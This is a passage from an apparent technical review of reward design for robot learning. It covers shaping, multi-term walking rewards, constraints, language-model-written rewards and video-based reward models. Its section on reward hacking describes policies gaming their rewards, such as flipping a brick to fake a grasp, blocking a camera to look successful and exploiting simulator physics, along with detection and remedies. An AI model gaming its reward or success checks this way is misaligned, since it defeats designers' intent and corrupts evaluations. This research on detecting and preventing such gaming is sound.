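$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R + F(s,a,s') + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

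This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and $Q^*-\Phi$ solves it.

For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the number of steps to the goal. Without discounting, the bicycle now earns 1 for each step towards the goal and loses 1 for each step away, so the eight-step loop earns 0. With γ = 0.99, the first lap earns about 0.8, but circling forever earns only 10 in shaping rewards, the same as the straight route, which also earns the 5 for arriving.

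The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an episode can end in either of two states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. After shaping, they are worth $100+10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$, so the state with no reward is worth more whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 in whichever state an episode ends, even if it ends only because time has run out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

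For the peg, suppose the potential rises from 0 to 0.9 as the tip approaches the bottom of the hole. Without discounting, the arm receives a total of 0.9 on the way down and loses it on the last step. It also receives 1 if it has seated the peg. Without the final deduction, an arm that ran out of time just short of the bottom would keep 0.9 despite failing.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task.

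The ideal potential is the best policy's value function, because each shaped reward then shows immediately whether an action was a mistake. In one grid-world test that Klassen describes, each move succeeded with a probability of 0.8, so the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Liang and colleagues note that a robot can also use a progress estimate from video as its potential. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one whose initial Q-values include the potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess that experience corrects, though a bad guess can slow learning.

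### A walking reward, term by term

Manipulation rewards often consist of a single success signal, but walking rewards can have more than 20 terms. *Booster Gym* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents one with 22. A policy trained with this reward in simulation then made a real Booster T1 humanoid walk. Fifty times a second, software multiplies each quantity in the table by its weight and adds the results.

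| Term | Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|---:|
| Survival | 1 for every step | 0.025 |
| Forward speed | Match to the command, from 0 to 1 | 1.0 |
| Sideways speed | Match to the command, from 0 to 1 | 1.0 |
| Turning speed | Match to the command, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Body height | Squared error | −20 |
| Body tilt | Squared tilt, from the direction of gravity | −5 |
| Vertical speed | Squared | −2 |
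| Rolling and pitching speed | Squared | −0.2 |
| Body acceleration | Squared | −0.0001 |
| Joint torque | Squared | −0.0002 |
| Torque relative to each motor's maximum | Squared | −0.01 |
| Mechanical power | Positive power only | −0.0002 |
| Joint speed | Squared | −0.0001 |
| Joint acceleration | Squared | −0.0000001 |
| Change in action | Squared difference from the last action | −1 |
| Joint limits | Joints beyond their limits | −1 |
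| Collisions | Number of collisions | −1 |
| Foot swing | Foot in the air when the gait cycle requires it | 3 |
| Foot slip | Squared speed of a foot on the ground | −0.1 |
| Foot direction | Squared difference from the body's direction | −1 |
| Foot roll | Squared sideways tilt | −0.1 |
| Foot spacing | Shortfall from a minimum distance | −1 |

The three speed terms define the task. Each has the form $\exp(-\text{error}^2/\sigma)$, which equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Wang and colleagues gave the foot-swing term the largest positive weight to encourage the robot to move its legs. Without this term, the robot could follow a slow command by shuffling. They measured each foot's height above the ground because their simulator estimated contact forces poorly.

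The weights are a poor guide to importance because the quantities have different units. A body 5 centimetres too low reduces the reward by 0.05 per step with a weight of 20, while changing all 12 joint targets by 0.1 radians reduces it by 0.12 with a weight of only 1.

The penalties can also add up to more than the positive terms. Falling ends the episode, so a clumsy robot might then do best by falling over immediately, like the arm that slams its peg into the table. Wang and colleagues prevent this by raising any negative total for a step to 0, but then all behaviour that would have scored below 0 scores the same.

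Walking needs so many terms partly because a robot can match a commanded speed while moving badly, for example by hopping or dragging a foot, whereas most bad movements would keep a peg from being seated. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) splits its reward into a task part for tracking the commanded speed and turning rate and a style part that discourages unwanted movements such as bouncing. Walking also continues indefinitely, so there is no final result to check.

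The usual training methods differ as well. Most walking policies start from random movements in a simulator, which automatically provides all the measurements in the table. Manipulation policies often start from demonstrations, which already contain sensible movements. The robotics company Figure uses examples for walking too. Its *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for imitating human walking trajectories, with further terms for speed, power and robustness.

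Engineers often add a reward term to correct one fault. Kosanovic, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a small humanoid to keep its balance while an operator moved its arms. They expected it to lean when its weight shifted, because stepping would lower its reward, so they added a large penalty for tilted feet to make it step instead.

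Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained the same T1 robot and the Unitree G1 to walk with fewer than ten reward terms instead of 22. They kept terms for speed tracking, survival, an upright body and smooth actions, and a few for pose and feet. The penalties started small, which made early exploration easier, and grew as the robot stayed up longer. Random pushes and rough ground also encouraged stable walking without extra reward terms.

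A real robot may lack the measurements that even a short reward requires. For example, it cannot measure its body's speed directly without an external system such as motion capture. *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) describes a reward that uses only the onboard motion sensor, which measures acceleration. Software compares the measured acceleration with the acceleration needed to reach the commanded speed, and adds up the measurements over time to estimate the actual speed. The reward gives a weight of 10 to matching the acceleration and 5 to holding the estimated speed, and subtracts 2 for a fall.

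With this reward, simulated G1 and T1 robots learned to walk from about 13 minutes of experience and fell about 440 times during training. The simulated sensor had no noise or bias. On a real robot, small errors in acceleration would accumulate in the speed estimate, and each fall would require a reset.

### Constraints instead of penalties

A penalty lets the robot trade damage for reward. For example, a peg policy may exceed a safe force if doing so saves enough time. A constraint sets a limit separately from the reward:

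$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le C$$

Here $c_t$ might be 1 whenever the force exceeds 30 newtons, and $C$ sets how much of this the engineer will tolerate. Unlike a penalty weight, the 30-newton limit has a physical meaning.

*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) reports that tuning a walking reward often takes several months. Its method uses three reward terms and handles hardware limits and movement style as constraints. The method worked for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot with changes to only one reward coefficient.

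*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) compared constraints with penalties on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. It treated a violation of a limit as a chance that the episode had ended. For each limit, that chance is at most 25 per cent, which it reaches when the violation is as large as the worst recent ones. At that maximum, the robot keeps 75 per cent of the step's reward, and later rewards also count for less. This preserves some learning signal near the limit. *CaT* (2024), which used the technique earlier, found that learning failed completely when it enforced constraints too strictly.

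The violation rate in the table is the share of steps at which the worst-performing joint exceeded a limit. The energy cost is the mechanical work divided by the robot's weight and the distance travelled.

| Training method | Violation rate | Energy cost | Terrain level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conventional reward with many terms | 13.3% | 0.64 | 3.0 |
| Speed and energy terms, no limits | 53.4% | 1.53 | 2.5 |
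| The same terms, limits as penalties | 1.9% | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| The same terms, limits as constraints | 0.5% | 0.28 | 3.1 |

The penalty result comes from three training runs, compared with 12 for the other methods. Kordos and colleagues tried three penalty weights, and only one produced a stable trot, so better tuning might narrow the gap. But a major reason to use constraints is to avoid that tuning. The method does not guarantee that the robot will stay within its limits when it runs.

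Removing the energy term while keeping the constraints raised the simulated terrain level to 3.7, but the robot bounded instead of trotting. On a real Go2, that policy failed all five attempts at a course with two platforms and a ramp, while the policy with the energy term completed four. A reward term that lowers the simulated score can therefore make a policy more reliable on hardware.

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi et al., 2025) replaces the entire reward function with constraints. A robot with six telescopic legs with wheels had to stand up from arbitrary poses, under constraints on its final pose, falls, body contact, leg speed and tilt. The algorithm gives each constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which it raises while the robot violates the constraint and lowers when the robot satisfies it by a margin.

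They also tried five hand-written rewards, all with a penalty for falling. One scored only the final pose, one penalized the distance from the upright pose at every step, and one rewarded each improvement in the pose. The other two gave a positive score for the pose at every step. None brought the robot to the target pose, although rewarding improvement came closest. With constraints, the robot stood up in simulation and in reality. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the constraints also covered body contact and tilt, which the rewards left out.

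### Reward code written by language models

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, automated the cycle of writing a reward, training a policy and revising the reward. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes several reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy on each function.
3. Software reports how well each policy performed, with statistics for each reward term.
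4. The language model uses this report to revise the most promising functions, and the cycle repeats.

*Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. A similar system, Text2Reward, wrote rewards that matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks, and it revised its rewards using human feedback.

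Eureka's statistics are the mean, minimum and maximum of each reward term. An average distance of 3 centimetres could mean that the peg had jammed at the rim or that the arm was hovering above the hole, and each fault needs a different correction. *RDA* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by analysing images of the robot's attempts to identify how it failed and which parts of the task it completed.

*RF-Agent* (2026) instead organizes the search over candidate reward functions as a tree. It compared this method with Eureka, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for both, partly because Eureka's original model, GPT-4, was expensive. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, so the comparison probably understates what either method could achieve with current models.

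Training the policies takes most of the compute. Eureka generates 16 reward functions per round by default, and each needs its own training run. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) used a smaller Eureka-style search as a baseline, with two rounds of two candidates. Each candidate still required training a policy from scratch for 2,250 updates on 4,096 simulated robots. The method is impractical on real hardware. If each policy needed the 800 robot hours that QT-Opt used, one round of 16 would take 12,800 robot hours.

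*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) has a language model rewrite the robot's control code after each trial instead of using reinforcement learning. Adaptation is much faster and takes far fewer resources, but peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

Eureka also needs a fitness function to judge the trained policies. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka's revisions depend on this function as well as the training statistics. Somebody must still write the test for whether the peg is seated. If that test wrongly accepts a peg resting on the rim, the search will favour any reward function that trains the arm to leave it there.

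## How robots exploit hand-written rewards

A robot can earn full reward for leaving a peg on the rim of its hole if the success test only approximates what the engineer wants. Robots can also earn reward by doing something that nobody thought to penalize, by producing a false sensor reading, or by making movements that work only because a simulator gets the physics wrong. These causes need different repairs, though a failure can have more than one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, distinguishes only between flawed rewards and insufficiently constrained environments, and calls the boundary between them fuzzy.

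### The upside-down brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. A reward for the finished stack alone taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never produced a stack. They therefore added rewards for parts of the task, including one for grasping the brick. One version of this reward failed as follows:

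1. The software recognised a grasp by checking whether a reference point on the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table. Only a held brick was supposed to get that high.
2. The reference point was on the brick's bottom face.
3. The arm turned the brick over. The bottom face was now on top and above the threshold, although the brick was still on the table.
4. The arm collected the grasping reward without lifting anything.

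DeepMind (2020) made this example well known, but described the reward as growing with the height of the brick's bottom face. Krakovna corrected this in a comment on *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*. The reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 centimetres, so the arm earned nothing extra by placing the upside-down brick on top of the other one.

Turning the brick over was easy, but finishing the stack earned more reward. The published reward function gives 0.25 per step for a grasp, which a flipped brick also earns, and 1 per step for a finished stack. In a 150-step episode, an arm that flips the brick on step 10 and leaves it there collects 35, while one that finishes the stack by step 50 collects at least 100. But an algorithm that has never produced a stack can only compare the flip with behaviors that earn less.

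Popov and colleagues attribute the failure to "the wrong reference point" and do not describe the correction. Their published test keeps the 3-centimetre threshold, so they probably fixed it by measuring a different point on the brick. They report two other failures. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it did not let go, because releasing the brick ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The final reward function also rewarded the arm for bringing the held brick closer to its place on the stack. The trained policy succeeded in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials.

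### Behaviour that nobody penalized

Simulated humanoids often train under a rule that ends the episode when the torso drops too low. In 2024, Batra and colleagues removed this rule while testing a method that searches for many different gaits. The method sorted gaits by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and the researchers had assumed zero was impossible. In their account to Dharna and colleagues, the simulated robot fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, so both values were close to zero. This did no harm because Batra and colleagues wanted variety, but an engineer who rewarded only forward speed might have got the same gait.

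In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025), a simulated robot hand learned to turn a nut using a reward that combined progress on the task with penalties for energy use and instability. These terms did not reliably stop the hand from pushing hard against the nut from below. The researchers made the simulated nut thicker, which ruled out this strategy without another penalty. The resulting policy lifted its fingers well clear of the nut and also worked on real hexagonal and cube-shaped nuts.

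Engineers can also combine a penalty with a physical limit. Baker and colleagues (2020) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with no boundary. The hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. To prevent this, the researchers enclosed the play area and penalized agents for leaving it.

### Sensors that can be fooled

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated claw to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked closer to success. All the clips came from one camera angle, and the claw learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Amodei and colleagues, who reported the case, added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The reward came from human preferences, but a hand-written reward based on images from a single camera has the same weakness.

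Dharna and colleagues also describe a case on physical hardware, though with a circuit rather than a robot. Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a circuit that was supposed to generate a steady 25-kilohertz signal. Their score rewarded any output that looked stable over a two-millisecond sample. Instead of generating a signal, the best circuit amplified radio waves from nearby computers, with its tracks acting as an antenna. These waves were steady enough to pass for two milliseconds but would have failed over a longer sample.

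A robot's own movements can also corrupt its sensors. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulated a fault modelled on motion-sensor failures in legged robots. Whenever the simulated robot moved fast enough and hit something hard enough, the faulty reading added ten times the contact force to its reward. A policy trained with the fault scored worse on the intended task than one trained without it.

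Reports of physical robots exploiting hand-written rewards are rare. The hardware evidence from 2026 mainly concerns rewards learned from data. In *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, a real Franka arm opened the wrong drawer after training in simulation. In an older mug-pushing experiment by Singh and colleagues, learning on a real arm with a fixed success classifier also produced a policy that never completed the task.

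### Errors in simulated physics

Physics engines can only approximate what happens when objects touch. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) notes that MuJoCo uses soft constraints, which let objects sink slightly into each other, while PhysX uses hard constraints and corrects any overlap. If such an approximation increases a policy's reward, the policy will learn to rely on it.

After Baker and colleagues enclosed the play area in their simulated hide-and-seek game, the seekers learned to surf over the hiders' walls on a box, because the simulator let agents push themselves forward even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall, where the seekers couldn't reach them.

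*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that grasping policies for robot hands often exploited unrealistic friction in simulation and then failed on the real hand. The researchers changed the training task to catching an object, which removed the contact before the grasp, where much of the exploitation took place. Correcting the reward would not have helped, because a firm grasp was the right goal and the error was in the simulator, which wrongly showed that the hand had achieved one.

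### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true reward. The pair is *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

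$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In one example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms. The true reward gives one point for each clean room, but the proxy reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

Training that moves the robot from the second policy to the first raises the proxy and leaves more of the house dirty.

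Now suppose the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom and ignores only the kitchen. If every policy either always cleans a room or never does, this proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward. But the proxy becomes hackable if policies can choose randomly whether to clean a room. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both measures. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 per cent of the time scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the first robot scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

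Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives all policies the same score. The reason is that the expected return is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. If two sets of weights produce different rankings, some small change in these counts raises one sum and lowers the other. Such a change is always possible when the policy gives every action some probability. Potential-based shaping is safe because it shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount.

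The result holds even among policies within a fixed margin of the best one, and among policies that are nearly deterministic. It does not hold for a finite list of policies if at least two of them behave differently. Some proxy is then unhackable even though it is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, whereas a robot arm moves continuously. The definition is also very strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of any two policies, even if their true returns differ by a tiny amount or training would never reach either of them. Skalse and colleagues accept that it may be too strict and stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust claims that a reward cannot be exploited, but it can't be used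 to estimate how likely exploitation is.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, offers a more practical definition of reward hacking. The proxy and true reward must be correlated under a base policy, such as one that copies human operators. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. Suppose an arm seats a peg in 60 per cent of attempts before training. Training that raises the proxy but lowers the success rate to 50 per cent counts as hacking, whereas an awkward new method that succeeds 70 per cent of the time does not.

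### Do more capable policies exploit rewards more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the size of the policy network, and in some tests the length of training, the precision of actions or the quality of observations. Five of the nine flawed rewards led to a lower true reward. In four of these, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size.

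In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled a car joining a motorway. The goal was a short average journey time, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, a behaviour that tests of small networks alone would not have revealed. The many cars on the motorway kept moving quickly, so the average speed rose, but the stopped car's journey became much longer.

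These early experiments did not involve robots, and they do not show that capability always makes hacking worse. In the Atari game, larger networks survived longer and scored better on both measures under one of the proxies. Later cases are also mixed. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 agent for the game NetHack that appeared to find a particular character in 40 per cent of attempts. It had actually learned to eat a mould that causes hallucinations, which sometimes made other monsters look like that character. Earlier agents had missed this exploit, and the agent's developers suspected that a stronger search had uncovered it.

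In Minecraft, by contrast, a more skilled agent could abandon an exploit. An agent trained by Baker and colleagues in 2022 earned rewards for items that a glitch displayed, even though it had not crafted them. The fake items were useless for making better tools, so an agent that had learned to craft properly earned more over a whole game by ignoring the glitch. For robots, later rewards should likewise depend on the real results of earlier stages. An arm that practises stacking often enough can then learn that merely turning a brick upside down does not help it build a stack.

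### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Engineers usually discover an exploit by training a policy and watching it, and then they change the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward this way. It then studied the practice in a simple grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps it spends without hunger. A reward function assigns one number to each combination of hunger and thirst.

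Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions. A function that worked well with one discount factor often worked badly with another. One function averaged a total score of about 13,000 with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,000 with 0.8. Across all the functions, the rankings under these two settings had a correlation of only 0.07. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect, with correlations below 0.15 in five of six comparisons.

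They also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to design a reward for the same task. Of the 22 participants whose results allowed a comparison, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted their reward, meaning they had rejected a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Because one algorithm was enough to count, the figure may exaggerate the problem.

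More seriously, 53 per cent of the 30 submitted rewards failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most participants rated how good each situation was and overlooked how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy was then to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step. The same oversight led the bicycle to ride in circles. Almost all participants added intermediate rewards, even though every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

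Overfitting a reward to one algorithm is probably harder to notice in robotics than in a grid world, because each test takes much longer and few teams will repeat it with a second algorithm. Comparisons between algorithms also become unreliable if researchers tuned the reward with only one of them. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) extends this concern to the rest of a humanoid training pipeline, including the rule for deciding when a robot is ready for harder terrain.

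### Which remedies help

One remedy is to evaluate the policy with a measurement that is not used in training. A camera that checks whether one brick rests on the other would have revealed the upside-down brick immediately. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) finds that such checks are often missing for robot hands. One system has a reported grasp success rate of 94.6 per cent in simulation, but no reported measure of how far the hand sinks into the object. Other systems check for this overlap in the human motions that the robot imitates, but not in the robot's own behaviour.

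The second measurement must not share the weaknesses of the first. The claw would also have fooled another camera beside the original. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studied simulated attempts that a robot's own success check had accepted, and tried to identify the false successes from the robot's joint readings. The useful signal came from speed differences of about one part in a thousand, too small for a real robot's sensors to detect. An independent measurement can also lose its value if an engineer keeps adjusting the reward until the second score improves, because the engineer is then optimizing that score too.

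Rewarding only the final physical state removes the intermediate rewards that a robot can collect without finishing the task. Popov and colleagues show that this can work for stacking bricks if the robot sometimes starts close enough to success. They began some attempts partway through the movements of an already trained policy, so the arm sometimes had little left to do. With only a reward for the finished stack, the arm then learned the whole task from less than an hour of simulated experience on 16 robots. Starting only from the table or with the brick already in the gripper was not enough.

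The final state still needs a precise description. Krakovna points out that a stacking test should check not only the brick's height but also that it is the right way up and lined up with the brick below. The test should also last long enough that one lucky reading doesn't count as success. In *EvoHIL* (2026), the success classifier can trigger a reward only if its output stays above a high threshold for several consecutive frames, though a person can also confirm a success directly. Force and damage along the way still need penalties or constraints.

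A further option is to keep the policy close to demonstrations, in which people have already done the task properly. A common method subtracts a KL penalty, which measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from that of a reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{demo}})$$

The weight $\beta$ scales the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If the reference policy turns the brick over in 1 per cent of attempts, raising that share to 90 per cent incurs a penalty of at least $3.8\beta$. If it already turns the brick over in 30 per cent of attempts, the minimum is only $0.8\beta$. The penalty is therefore most useful against behaviour that is rare in the demonstrations, but a large $\beta$ also prevents the robot from finding methods much better than those it was shown.

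Demonstrations can also constrain only part of a policy's behavior. *ConCent* (2026) requires the simulated policy to follow the pattern of contact from one real demonstration but leaves other aspects of the movement free. The constraint is meant to prevent unrealistic contacts that a simulator may reward. Policies trained this way transferred to real tasks such as insertion, whereas unconstrained policies transferred unreliably.

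A policy's distance from a trusted policy is an unreliable sign of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, but each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. In CriticHack, policies that exploited the reward had moved about as far from their starting point as policies that didn't exploit it.

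## Reward models that judge success and progress from video

Each reward described so far is specific to one task. A VLA that follows hundreds of different instructions would need hundreds of such rewards, and someone would have to check each one for exploits.

A general reward model avoids this by taking the written instruction as input, along with images or video of the attempt. Most recent ones build on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text. Such a model already associates the word "drawer" with what drawers look like, so it may be able to judge a task that nobody has collected examples of.

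### Five questions about one attempt

Liang and colleagues sort 114 of these models into five families by what their output represents. A score of 0.7 could mean that the task has a 70 per cent chance of being done or that it is 70 per cent complete, and a robot should treat the two differently. The table shows what an accurate model from each family would output if a robot dropped a mug halfway through carrying it to a shelf.

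| Family | Question | Methods | Reaction to the dropped mug |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | 12 | Not done |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | 29 | Falls from about 50 per cent to near 0 |
| Relative | Which is better? | 23 | Prefers the moment before the drop |
| Temporal value | What is still to come? | 26 | More seconds left, but perhaps almost the same expected return |
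| Hybrid | Several of these at once | 24 | For example, low progress and not done |

The expected return depends on the policy that continues the attempt, so it may hardly change when the robot drops a mug. If the robot nearly always picks the mug up again, success is still likely. The value function of π\*0.6 belongs to this family, as does RynnValue, which estimates the seconds left until completion and therefore gives a slow robot a worse score than a fast one in the same situation.

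Relative models often give each attempt a utility $u$ and turn differences in utility into probabilities:

$$P(A \text{ is better than } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

Adding 5 to every utility doesn't change these probabilities, so the utilities only rank attempts, as a person's comparisons do. Other relative models compare two moments of the same attempt. Robo-Dopamine, for example, outputs a number between −1 and 1 for the change from one state to another, and software chains these numbers into a progress curve.

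### GVL: progress on shuffled frames

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, estimate progress with a vision-language model that has had no robot training at all. Their method, Generative Value Learning or GVL, works as follows:

1. Software takes 30 frames from the video, whatever its length.
2. It shows the model the instruction and the first frame, as a picture of the task before any progress, and then the frames in random order.
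3. The model writes a completion percentage from 0 to 100 for each frame. It can see all the frames and its own earlier answers, which helps to keep the percentages consistent.
4. Software puts the percentages back into the order of the video.

The frames are shuffled because a model that receives them in order tends to output steadily rising numbers, whether or not the robot achieves anything. Without the order, the model has to base each number on what the frame shows. The first frame stays in place because many robot videos look just as plausible backwards. For instance, a video of an arm closing a drawer looks like one of the arm opening it when played in reverse.

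GVL needs no training labels, though the prompt can include other shuffled videos with the correct percentages. These examples improve the estimates even when they show a different task, or a person instead of a robot.

Ma and colleagues introduced a metric called value-order correlation to test the method on many datasets. It measures how closely the order of a video's frames by predicted progress matches their order in time. The result is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A good model should score close to 1 on a competent demonstration.

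GVL's quality depends heavily on the model it uses. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GVL with Gemini 1.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.74 on one robot dataset and −0.01 on another. Using the much newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, Liang and colleagues measured 0.79 on a different set of videos.

Ma and colleagues trained robots on recorded data, using GVL to pick out successful demonstrations from mixed collections for a policy to copy. They also used GVL in advantage-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a higher estimated advantage. Neither use lets a policy search for behaviour that GVL wrongly scores highly, so both are less demanding tests of GVL than live practice.

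### RoboReward: a grade from 1 to 5

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOREWARD*, first tested what kind of reward a model should learn to predict. They used three simulated manipulation tasks, where the simulator provides the correct reward. They trained one vision-language model to predict success or failure, one to predict progress as a number from 0 to 1, and one to predict progress in five levels. They then used each model's prediction to reward a policy at the end of every attempt.

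Both kinds of learned progress reward worked nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal, while the learned success reward worked much worse. The simulator's signal was also binary, so the gap probably came from errors in the learned success reward rather than its yes-or-no form. Labeling a failure as a success gives it the full reward, whereas grading progress one level too high on the five-level scale adds only a quarter of the range. Lee and colleagues chose five levels because people can assign them more consistently than exact percentages.

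They then needed videos of failures, because Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations, contains almost only successes. They made failures from these videos in two ways. The first was to pair a video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot shows only partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it is to clean the pot. The second was to cut a video short before the robot had finished, leaving the instruction unchanged.

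Language models wrote the new instructions and grades, and a further check removed examples whose grade did not fit the video. A grade of 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement. Lee and colleagues added real policy attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites test robot policies and score each attempt. They then fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3-VL on 45,072 graded videos.

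On 2,831 test videos whose grades people had checked, the 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward was wrong by an average of 0.67 levels. GPT-5 mini was wrong by 0.69, and the other general-purpose models by more. Errors varied widely between datasets, and RoboReward's was 1.39 on one two-armed robot.

Much of this result comes from the manufactured failures. Training without them raised the average error of the 4-billion-parameter version from 0.85 to 1.45, but most of the test datasets also contained failures manufactured in the same way. On the attempts from RoboArena, where the failures were natural, the error was 0.81 with the manufactured failures in training and 0.80 without them. The manufactured failures therefore helped the model recognise similar failures, but there is no sign that they helped it recognise the failures of real policies.

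Lee and colleagues also trained a real WidowX arm on two tasks that RoboReward had not seen. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---:|---:|
| No reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person judging success | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robot reasoning, had an average error of 0.91 levels on the test videos. A difference of about a quarter of a level in average error therefore accompanied a large difference in what the arm learned. In the simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy also correlated with the success of the policy trained on it, with a correlation of 0.83.

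### Robometer: progress, success and comparison

Training RoboReward requires a grade for every video. Grading failed attempts takes work because their progress can rise and fall several times. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning from comparisons. The model only has to learn that a successful attempt was better than a failed one, so nobody has to decide whether the failed attempt was 40 or 60 per cent complete.

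Their training set, RBM-1M, has more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people and simulated attempts. It includes many failures with no grade. During training, the model receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. Using the same number of frames prevents it from judging quality by length. It learns three outputs:

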